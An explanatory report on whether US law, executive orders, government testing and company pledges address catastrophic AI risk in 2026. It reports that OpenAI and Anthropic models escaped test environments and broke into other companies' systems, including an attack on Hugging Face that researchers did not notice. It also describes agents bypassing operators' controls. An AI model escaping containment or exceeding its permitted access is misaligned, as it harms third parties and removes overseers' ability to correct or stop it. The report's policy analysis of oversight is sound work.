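# Do existing US measures address catastrophic AI risk? The evidence and the officials' arguments over further regulation

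## What is in dispute, and what counts as a catastrophic AI risk?

No US federal statute requires developers of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems to test them, meet a safety standard or report accidents. The existing measures are a presidential order on AI and cybersecurity, testing agreements between developers and a Commerce Department centre, public promises by the companies, general criminal and liability law, and statutes in a few states. In 2026 models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped their test environments and broke into other companies' systems, and officials began to argue seriously about whether these measures could prevent or contain something much worse. The argument will continue into 2027, when Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress and Donald Trump remains president.

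### The two positions

Officials who think the present measures suffice point first to existing law. Hacking, fraud and murder are crimes whatever tool the criminal uses, and Trump's order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who break into computers with AI. Companies whose products do harm can also expect lawsuits, and David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI czar, says this liability gives developers reason enough to be careful, according to The Straits Times' *Trump brushes off AI doomsaying to guard US lead over China*. The officials also cite the testing agreements and the companies' pledges. Trump told his followers that the government has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the industry, according to Acharya and Jackson's *Trump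 says US has tools to keep AI safe*. Sacks argues that adding compulsory rules would concentrate power in a few large AI companies and give China an opening to overtake the United States.

Officials who want Congress to act accept most of that list but deny that it is enough. A pledge binds only the companies that make it, and only for as long as they choose to keep it. Prosecutors and courts act after the harm, which is much less tolerable for an epidemic than for a stolen credit card. The government can examine only what developers choose to show it, and the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* warned of gaps in the June order's coverage if major developers decline to take part. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, therefore want to make federal testing a condition of release, under a bill described in Biometric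 Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Others would settle for compulsory safety plans, outside audits and accident reports.

Party affiliation explains little of this disagreement. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's survey published after the midterm elections, found both Democrats and Republicans supporting bills for mandatory rules. The Straits Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross have pressed for stronger protections inside the administration, while Sacks and the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, have resisted. Much of the dispute is about timing. Criminal law and liability take effect after somebody has been harmed, whereas testing, standards and licences are meant to apply beforehand.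 Controls that act after the harm can satisfy someone who expects the worst AI accidents to be larger versions of ordinary ones, but not someone who thinks the first bad one could kill thousands.

### Frontier models and the three dangers

The dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and a few other companies train these models and are called frontier developers. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", and several have based theirs on the amount of computing used in training. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's online collection of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), sets the threshold at more than 10^26 arithmetic operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros). The count includes later rounds of refinement as well as the original training run.

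The amount of computing used to train a model is a crude measure of its danger, but developers can work out before training whether a model will exceed a computing threshold, whereas its abilities can't be measured until it exists. California's legislators had enough doubts about their threshold to order a yearly review of it, and they acknowledged in the law's findings that models from smaller companies might one day pose catastrophic risks too. The June order instead selects models by their measured hacking ability, using a classified threshold.

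Three dangers dominate the debate, and they work differently.

The worry about biological and chemical weapons (lawmakers usually add nuclear and radiological ones) is that a model could help someone who wants to kill many people but lacks the training. A model that answers follow-up questions and corrects mistakes could take the place of an expert. This could happen even if the model only does what its user asks.

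A person may use an AI model to carry out a large cyberattack, or the model may carry one out itself. In April 2026, according to The Straits Times, Anthropic warned that its Mythos system was so good at finding unknown software flaws that only trusted partners could have it. Defenders can use the same skill to find and repair the flaws first.

Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its operators' intentions in a way they cannot correct or stop. It can happen without a malicious human, and it can overlap with the other dangers. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software, without OpenAI's researchers noticing. The episode was both a cyberattack and an escape from control.

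### Catastrophic risk in numbers

SB 53, which California enacted on 29 September 2025, turns these worries into a legal definition. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it. The harm must arise from a single incident, and in that incident the model must do at least one of these things:

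- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had done it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition's limits matter as much as its numbers. Information available in much the same form elsewhere does not count, unless the other source is itself an AI model of this general type. Lawful activity of the federal government, including military and intelligence uses, does not count either. The harm must also come from a "single incident", which excludes harm that builds up slowly. Two thousand separate million-dollar frauds would not qualify, though together they would cost twice the threshold. But the definition requires only a risk of harm, so a model that evades its controls without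 hurting anyone may still be good evidence that the risk exists.

The figure of 50 people is not derived from science. An earlier version of SB 53 set it at 100, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. By September 2025, the committee was analysing a bill with the lower number.

A bill before Congress closely copies California's criteria. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues on 23 July 2026, as the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte (2026) announced. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) keeps California's thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion, its single-incident requirement and its computing threshold. It also differs from California's law, mostly in small ways but in one large one.

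Under California's SB 53, help with a weapon counts as a catastrophic risk only if the weapon is chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear, and a cyberattack counts only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Suppose a criminal gang uses a frontier model to write an attack on a hospital network and supervises every step. On a plain reading, the attack falls outside SB 53's definition, however many patients die, unless the model also evades someone's control. The federal bill adds cyber weapons to the list of weapons, so it covers the gang's attack.

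The bill also replaces "expert-level" help with help that is "not publicly available", which tests how new the assistance is rather than how good. Help with a crude but unpublished technique could therefore meet the federal definition but not California's. Finally, the bill excludes falling share prices from the $1 billion threshold, so an AI accident that wiped billions off a company's stock but caused no other damage would not reach it. California's definition of property doesn't mention share prices.

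### Who can make a rule, and who can unmake it

The measures in dispute take four legal forms, which differ in how firmly they bind a company and in how easily a new government, or a company that changes its mind, can remove them.

| Form | Who makes it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | Congress, with the president's signature or a two-thirds vote of each chamber over a veto | Everyone within its terms, companies included | Congress, by passing another statute; the courts, if it conflicts with the Constitution |
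| Agency rule | A federal agency, using power that a statute gives it, normally after public notice and comment | The companies and people within its terms | The agency, normally by the same procedure; Congress; the courts |
| Executive order | The president alone | Federal agencies; private companies only where existing law lets the president command them | The same or any later president, by signature; Congress or the courts in some cases |
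| Voluntary commitment | A company | Nobody, as a matter of law, unless the company also signs a contract | The company |

States pass statutes of their own, which bind companies doing business there until Congress displaces them, a step that lawyers call preemption.

A federal statute is the hardest of the four to obtain. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, put the incoming Democratic majorities at at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so a bill that Trump opposes needs many Republican votes.

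Agency rules depend on statutes. If the FRONTIER Act passed, for example, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to issue regulations on the minimum contents of developers' safety plans. That official could also raise the computing threshold by regulation but not lower it, so Congress would have to legislate again if smaller models turned out to be dangerous.

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), on 30 October 2023. Its revocation in January 2025 showed how quickly an executive order can be undone. The order covered subjects from the safety of AI systems to discrimination and lost jobs, according to the summary in AGORA's *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* (2023). It also required AI companies to share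 safety test results with the government, as the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2026) noted in its coverage of Trump's June order. Biden could impose this duty on private companies because he relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War statute that gives presidents certain powers over industry.

The order lasted less than fifteen months. Trump revoked it through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, and informed the Speaker of the House in a letter printed as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Congress did not vote, and no agency had to hear objections first. If the duty to share test results had been in a statute, Trump would have needed Congress to repeal it.

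Trump's own June order could be treated the same way, and it is weaker to begin with. It rules out any reading that would authorise compulsory licensing of AI models, and its standard closing provisions create no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. Still, the label "voluntary" can mislead in practice. Within weeks of the signing, the Commerce Department briefly imposed export controls on Anthropic, and both Anthropic and OpenAI then behaved as if the order were mandatory, people familiar with the matter told The Straits Times. Officials' requests carry more weight when they can penalise a company, but that pressure depends on who holds office and what they want, and companies have no written rule to consult in advance.

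### Five questions for any measure

A measure's legal form determines how durable it is, but whether it would do anything about a catastrophe depends on its content. Five questions help assess that content.

1. Which dangers does it cover? The June order's threshold measures hacking ability, so a model with a gift for designing pathogens and none for hacking would pass beneath it.

2. Does the government learn of a danger in time? An escape that hurts nobody is the cheapest warning anyone will get. Under SB 53, however, loss of control is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or bodily injury, although some kinds of deception by a model count without any injury. The FRONTIER Act has no injury condition for loss of control.

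3. Is there a standard to meet? A duty to publish a safety plan is different from a duty to have a good one. The FRONTIER Act contains a standard of sorts, under which a model's expected benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two honest assessors could apply that to one model and disagree.

4. Can anyone stop the model? Somebody outside the company may need the power to halt its training, its release or its use inside the company. The last of these is easy to overlook. The OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face included unreleased ones, and a check at the moment of release would have come too late for them.

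5. What follows a breach? Some rules carry a fine even when nobody has come to harm, some laws apply only afterwards, and a broken promise may cost a company nothing but embarrassment. The threat of damages also has a ceiling, since no company can pay out more than it is worth, and the worst cases under discussion would cost more than that.

### Federal steps, July 2023 to December 2026

- July 2023: Biden obtains voluntary safety commitments from AI companies, with a second round in September, as Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) recounts.
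- 30 October 2023: Biden signs Executive Order 14110.
- 20 January 2025: Trump revokes it.
- 23 January 2025: Trump signs Executive Order 14179, which tells agencies to remove barriers to US leadership in AI, according to the law firm McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security*.
- June 2025: the Commerce Department renames its AI testing institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, later CAISSI), in a statement that Longterm Wiki indexes.
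- July 2025: the White House publishes an AI Action Plan that pairs deregulation with security evaluations and biosecurity measures, on the summary in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025).
- First half of 2026: the White House proposes a national framework with no new regulator and with preemption of state AI laws, summarised in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026).
- 2 June 2026: Trump signs the June order, Executive Order 14409.
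- Early July 2026: the Commerce Department lifts its export controls on Anthropic.
- 23 July 2026: Obernolte and Trahan introduce the FRONTIER Act.
- 29 September 2026: six companies sign the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary safety pledge, and Trump orders agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".
- 4 October 2026: Trump puts Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force, as Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported; its recommendations are due in 120 days, about 1 February 2027.
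- November 2026: House members from both parties form an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, and Trahan is reworking the FRONTIER Act, Lau and colleagues report.
- 3 December 2026: the task force and the Accord's signatories set target dates between 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 for internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

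## What does the federal government check before a model is released?

The federal government checks a frontier model before release only if the developer agrees. A developer can submit the model for review under the June order, which focuses on hacking ability and puts security agencies in charge. It can also sign a testing agreement with CAISI, the Commerce Department centre, whose tests also cover biological and chemical weapons. OpenAI works with both. Neither arrangement lets officials require a developer to hand over a model or block its release.

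### The June order, step by step

The order gave three agencies 60 days, until 1 August 2026, to set up the review. They are the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA, the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, which defends civilian networks). The official text in the Federal Register gives the Commerce Department only a consulting role, through its National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It doesn't mention CAISI, the part of NIST that was already testing models.

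The agencies' first task was to build a classified benchmark to test a model's "advanced cyber capabilities" and to set the level at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". There is a reasonable case for keeping the tests secret, because developers could train their models to pass a published test and attackers might learn from it what to try. But secrecy also means that outsiders can't tell whether the threshold catches most of the dangerous models or only one or two.

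The director of the NSA decides which models qualify, in consultation with the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. According to a legal briefing, Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity* (2026), this gives the NSA director final authority. A developer can ask for a ruling while its model is still in development. Officials share their assessments only "as appropriate", so the company may never learn in full why its model qualified.

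The developer of a covered model may then give the government access for up to 30 days before the date the developer plans to release the model to other "trusted partners". News reports usually describe this as 30 days before public release, but partners may have a model long before the public does, as with Anthropic's Mythos. The order sets no minimum, so a developer that offers three days is still within its terms.

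The government and the developer can choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let partners such as power companies repair their own software first. The order separately directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain such tools. But early access is also commercially valuable, and officials who help choose the partners can use it to reward friends. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* quotes Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warning of "weaponization against companies" in conflict with the administration. His worry had some basis, because the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which bars defence contractors from using its technology. Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

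The order also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws within 30 days. Mythos alone had found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers, Tom's Hardware reports. That many are hard to manage because several companies may scan the same program, some of the reported flaws may not be real, and software makers can't patch everything at once. The clearinghouse is supposed to divide up the scanning, confirm the flaws and decide which repairs come first. Companies join voluntarily, but it could still reduce the damage from a model whose developer had no contact with the government, because no attacker can use a flaw that has been repaired.

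The order's clause against compulsory licensing applies only to the section on frontier models. Under the clause, nothing in that section may be read "to authorize the creation of a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing a model. The order's general provisions leave each agency its existing legal authority, so an official who wanted to stop a model would have to use a power from outside that section.

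The order does not specify what officials should do if their findings alarm them. The classified threshold determines which models they examine, and there is no second threshold for models too dangerous to release.

### From 90 days to 30

Earlier drafts of the order were stricter. In the spring, officials briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on a planned order, and an early draft would have made the vetting compulsory, according to reports cited by Tom's Hardware. The draft that reached Trump in May had a 90-day review window. He was due to sign it on 21 May, and the White House had already invited AI executives, according to *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026).

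Trump pulled out hours beforehand, saying he didn't want the federal government to slow down innovation. David Sacks had reportedly raised concerns, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a briefing by the lobbying firm BGR. Twelve days later, Trump privately signed a version with a 30-day window.

Accounts differ on how much else changed. BGR calls the signed order "scaled-back", while Lennett describes the May draft as nearly identical. Both could be right if the main difference was the length of the review. The evidence for Sacks's part in the cancellation is second-hand, but it fits what he was arguing at the time. White House advisers including Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could slow deployment, whoever ran it, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished as Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing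 Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. The article describes the signed order as a win for Bessent and Cairncross, the officials who wanted stronger protections. They got a review led by security agencies, but it is shorter and companies can decline it, which favors their opponents.

### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the framework on time. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported on 3 August that a White House official had confirmed the framework was final, given no details, and said that industry partners would come in the next day to discuss it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026).

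Reports conflict on whether the framework itself is classified. Constantin reports that the benchmarks and thresholds are classified but the framework is only unpublished. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026), relaying what three sources told the news site Axios, says the framework is classified too. If Constantin is right, the White House could publish the framework without declassifying anything.

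Axios's sources also said that officials review closed models, which developers keep under their own control, and exempt open-source models, which anyone can download. They said the review takes place in secure environments, and that for those 30 days there are limits on employees using the new model inside the company. Those limits would be important if true, but the claim comes from anonymous sources by way of a second outlet, and the order itself contains nothing about employees.

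The reported exemption for open-source models is hard to justify on safety grounds, because nobody can recall copies of an open model that turns out to be dangerous, while a developer can withdraw a closed one.

Neither the administration nor the companies must release the findings of a review or even say whether a company took part, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, published on 10 September. When a developer says nothing, the public can't tell whether its model was reviewed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted its new GPT-6 Astra model, and he called the process "productive". His remark doesn't show what officials found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

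The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, wrote to the White House asking it to publish the framework. A coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the same, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Stan objects to the secrecy partly because it favors the large companies, which have read the rules. Officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview, and a newcomer can't prepare for a review whose terms it hasn't seen. No public version had appeared by early December.

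In October, CAISI, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for handling accidents during AI training and testing, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises. The practices deal with AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) that bypass their operators' controls without being told to. They advise developers to watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that the agent is contained before it resumes work, and notify the government. They don't cover what officials test for or what they have found.

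### What CAISSI tests

CAISSI began under President Biden as the AI Safety Institute. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes it as industry's main government contact for testing commercial AI. It leads unclassified evaluations of AI abilities that may threaten national security, focusing on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks, biological threats and chemical weapons.

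If the developer agreed, CAISSI could therefore examine a model that was dangerous in biology or chemistry but fell below the June order's hacking threshold.

The centre has had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since the Biden administration. In 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI, as CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reported. The new agreements cover testing before release, assessment afterwards and joint research. The parties also renegotiated the older agreements to match directives from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

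These agreements are voluntary, and CAISI's description of its role does not include any power to make a developer hand over, fix or delay a model. The centre also represents the United States abroad "to guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which is an odd duty to combine with safety testing.

CAISI's published work includes evaluations of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. Both are open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, so CAISI needed no agreement to test them and had no developer's secrets to protect. NIST also lists a joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute and an arrangement with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to evaluate models that federal agencies may use. These evaluations give officials some influence, since an agency can decline to buy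 a model, but they don't keep the model off the market.

Even with full access to a model, evaluators could not determine whether it is safe. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist interviewed for Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, says there is no standard process for testing how safely AI agents behave in the real world. Older methods check only the final answer, such as whether an agent booked the right flight, so they miss serious mistakes made along the way. To catch these, evaluators need to read every step the agent took, which is slow.

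CAISI has little money for this work. The Associated Press calls the centre "tiny" and puts its allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year for the tasks that Trump's AI Action Plan assigns to it. IFP is lobbying for a larger budget, so its estimate may be generous, but the centre would still be short of money if it needed only half that amount.

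### Who directs CAISSI

The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, a former Anthropic researcher, within days of his arrival. Some officials attributed his removal to the administration's feud with Anthropic, according to a Wall Street Journal report published in the Hindustan Times. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

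In June, officials including Cairncross told CAISI to stop publishing its model assessments while agencies carried out the new order, people familiar with the matter told the Journal. The White House also had the centre remove an announcement about working with Microsoft, Google and xAI. Testing continued internally. Some administration officials were annoyed with Cairncross because they thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing. OpenAI lobbied to preserve the centre's role. By August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped.

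The halt in the centre's publishing was either partial or temporary, so the Associated Press overstated it when it wrote in November that the centre "has stopped publishing its research". NIST lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model that Z.ai released on 16 June, after the Journal had reported the instruction to stop. CAISSI also helped to write the October guidance on accidents.

The White House then moved to take more direct control. On 12 October Reuters relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. According to the story, which CNA published as *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, they would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official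 told The Information that CAISSI's leaders needed to be closer to where the White House makes its AI decisions because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

On 8 November two former officials told the Associated Press (AP), on condition of anonymity, that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could alter or mute CAISSI's findings to suit the industry. Others think closeness to the president could bring it more prominence and perhaps more money. The AP's article contains no example of an altered finding. The White House didn't answer specific questions about CAISSI and instead issued a statement about the Super Intelligence Force and a risk report that Trump has commissioned from his science and technology advisers.

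The coordination argument has some force because test results are of little use unless they reach someone who can act on them. But CAISSI cannot block a release, so much of its influence depends on whether others believe its reports. An assessment that has passed through the White House will be less persuasive, especially when the president likes or dislikes the company behind the model. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, raised a different doubt with the Associated Press. He asked what government testing is for if the largest companies are also hiring outside evaluators. CNA reports that the Accord's signatories have agreed to do so by the end of December.

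### An example: one new model

Suppose a company finishes a closed model in January 2027 and finds it unusually good at breaking into computers. The company plans to release it to partners on 1 March and to the public on 1 April. The June order imposes no duty on the company at any stage, though other laws, including California's, still apply.

| Stage | What the developer may do | What it may refuse | What officials may do |
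|---|---|---|---|
| January: is the model covered? | Ask for a ruling | To ask, or to supply the model | Run the classified tests on a model they have; the NSA director decides |
| From 30 January: early access | Open the model to officials, on agreed confidentiality terms | Any access, or more than a few days of it | Test the model and share what they choose |
| February: the tests reveal a serious danger | Repair the model, postpone it or restrict who gets it | All of these | Warn the company; send software flaws to the clearinghouse |
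| 1 March: trusted partners | Choose them together with officials | Officials' suggestions | Propose partners |
| 1 April: public release | Release the model, and say whether it took part | To disclose that it took part, or the results | Nothing, under the order |
| At any time: biological and chemical tests | Sign an agreement with CAISSI | To sign | Run the tests that the agreement allows |

If the testers discovered in February that the model could take over a control system used by many water utilities, the clearinghouse could help the system's maker prepare a patch, but the utilities might need months to install it. The order lets the developer decide whether to delay the release in the meantime. The developer would have good reasons to wait, including the lawsuits that could follow if it ignored an official warning, but it would also have a reason to release the model if a rival was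 about to launch a similar one.

In practice a large developer would find it hard to refuse the review, as the export controls on Anthropic suggested. Refusing could also damage a company's reputation, according to Mondaq. This pressure works best on companies that officials are already watching. If a less prominent developer never asks for a ruling, the agencies may not test its model until after its release.

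## What have the companies promised, and what holds them to it?

Federal officials can test a frontier model only if its developer lets them, so a lot depends on what developers do voluntarily. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising to monitor their own models and have outsiders check the monitoring. Technology companies have made similar promises since 2023. No federal law requires them to keep these promises, but they have other reasons to, including the fear of lawsuits and the opinion of their own staff. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each stopped some work without being ordered to, but Anthropic also dropped one of the industry's best-known safety promises.

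### The wording of the Accord

The Accord fits on one page. It calls on each company to set up four "layers" of controls and audits, which National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* lists:

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it does what its developers intend) during training and after release. They should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and models that hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
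2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and whether the company is fixing the problems they reveal.
3. An independent auditor or evaluator from outside the company, who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from both and makes sure that problems get fixed.

This goes further than the June order because it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, and because it applies while a model is still in training.

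The signatories cautiously wrote that "we believe each company should implement" the four layers. Connor Martin, a former Treasury official who negotiated security agreements with companies, objects to this wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, published two days after the signing. He writes that any government lawyer would strike out "believe" and "should" because nobody could prove such a sentence false. He finds the word "will" only near the end, where the companies say they "will meet regularly to establish standards and best practices".

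Martin may be slightly too harsh. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* reports that the signatories also declared the controls critical to safe development whether or not they become law, and committed their companies to adopting them. That is a promise of sorts, but the companies gave no date for keeping it. Luiza Jarovsky, an AI governance specialist cited in Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked*, pointed out that the Accord neither defines "alignment" and "robust internal controls" nor proposes a measure for them.

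The promise to meet could give the companies some protection from antitrust law, which competitors risk breaking if they agree to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had asked in September for the government to waive those restrictions so that the laboratories could work together on safety. Martin thinks Trump's signature could plausibly signal that federal enforcers would tolerate such cooperation, although he calls it unclear. A company's lawyers would want a firmer assurance before letting it discuss release dates with a rival.

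Both sides in Washington can use another sentence: "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." Amodei told reporters that the Accord was only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who opposes compulsory rules, announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Supporters of legislation can answer that six companies have now endorsed the main elements of a safety law and will find it harder to call such a law unworkable.

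Several large technology companies attended the White House meeting but did not sign the Accord. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* names Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, among the guests. Both companies develop AI models. The Accord also doesn't cover developers that weren't invited.

### The foreign-investment test

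Martin used to be deputy director of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks. The committee can let a risky deal go ahead if the parties agree to conditions. By law, their agreement must be effective, verifiable, monitorable, and enforceable. Martin proposes judging the Accord by the same test, and he finds that it leaves others to create conditions that would pass.

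The four layers would probably help if a company carried them out in good faith. An internal team with real authority could catch a badly configured test environment, and directors who have read an auditor's warning can't later claim ignorance. But the Accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop training a model or keep it from the public. Each company decides what counts as a problem and as a fix. Wheeler (2026) likewise objects, in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

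Outsiders could verify some of this, such as whether a company has a board committee and an auditor. It is much harder to establish whether the controls work, and for that the Accord depends almost entirely on the auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the Accord provides for no common auditor appointed by the government and no single method of testing. Two auditors could therefore examine two companies in quite different ways and both report no problems, and a company that disliked a strict auditor could hire a more lenient one.

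The National Law Review compares the arrangement to auditing in banks and public companies, where managers should not be the only judges of their own controls. The comparison is fair but limited. Financial auditors check a company's books against accounting standards set by others, and auditors of public companies have their own regulator. AI auditors have no agreed standards yet, and under the Accord they answer to the client's board.

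The companies' promises are weakest on monitoring and enforcement. The companies did not agree to penalties or a supervising agency. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but a company that ignores it faces no stated consequences (The News International, *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission might still act against a misleading promise.

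Suppose that in March 2027 an auditor finds that a company's monitoring misses one in three attempts by an AI agent to reach outside systems. The auditor tells the board committee, which tells management. Management replies that a repair will take four months and that a rival will launch a competing model in six weeks. The directors approve the release and schedule the repair for summer. The company still has its controls, team, auditor and committee, and can say it is dealing with the problem. Nothing in the Accord requires anyone to tell the government or the public. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants auditors to report to a federal agency, according to The News International. Officials could then learn of the danger in time, but they would still need the power to act on it.

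The foreign-investment committee gets firm promises because the president can block a foreign purchase on national security grounds, which gives the buyer a strong reason to accept clear duties and fulfill them. The six signatories needed no federal permission to release their models, so Trump could ask for little more than they were willing to give.

The loose wording is justified where it leaves the choice of tests open. Developers know far more about these systems than regulators do, and detailed technical rules could soon be obsolete, as the National Law Review argues. An auditor who can adapt the tests to each new model might also catch more than a fixed checklist would. But these reasons don't justify leaving open whether the company will hire an auditor, by what date, or who will see the findings.

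### Earlier promises and how well companies kept them

The Accord is the latest of several public commitments. In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, agreed with the Biden White House to have both staff and outsiders test their models before release, to protect the models from theft and to report publicly on what they could do. Others joined later. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish their own safety protocols, covering tests, evaluations and risk thresholds, according to Longterm Wiki's *16 companies committed to publish frontier AI safety protocols*. They also agreed that a company should not develop or release a model if it couldn't keep the risk below its threshold.

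| Commitment | Companies | Main promise | Promise to stop? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House, 2023 | 7 at first, more later | Test models before release, secure them, report on them | No |
| Seoul, May 2024 | 16 at first | Publish a safety protocol with risk thresholds | Yes, at a threshold the company sets |
| Companies' own frameworks | 12 by December 2025 | Test for named dangers and add safeguards as abilities grow | In some; the company can rewrite it |
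| The Accord, September 2026 | 6 | Four layers of controls and audits | No |

On the question of stopping, the Accord is a step backwards from Seoul. Martin also finds it less detailed than the commitments of 2023.

The Seoul promise produced public documents. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted twelve companies with published frontier safety policies in a December 2025 review, which Longterm Wiki reproduces. All six of the Accord's signatories were already on the list, as were Microsoft and Amazon. Ten of the twelve were among the original 16 companies at Seoul; the exceptions were Nvidia and the start-up Magic. By METR's count, then, six of the original 16 had not published a qualifying policy ten months after the deadline they had accepted.

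In such a framework, a developer typically names a few dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and says how it will test for them. It then commits to stronger safeguards once a model reaches a given level of ability. This is more useful than the Accord's general language because an outsider can compare the framework with what the developer does. But the developer usually runs the tests, interprets the results and decides whether the safeguards are good enough, and it can also change the framework.

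Jennifer Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how well companies have kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* turns the eight commitments of 2023 into a detailed scoring rubric and applies it to 16 companies. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was only a little over half. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, the files of numbers that a thief would need to run a trained model. The average score for this was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

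The researchers used only what companies had disclosed, so a company could score zero either because it protects its model weights badly or because it hasn't described how it protects them. Companies have decent reasons to keep quiet about security, but outsiders can't hold them to a promise if they can't tell whether it has been kept.

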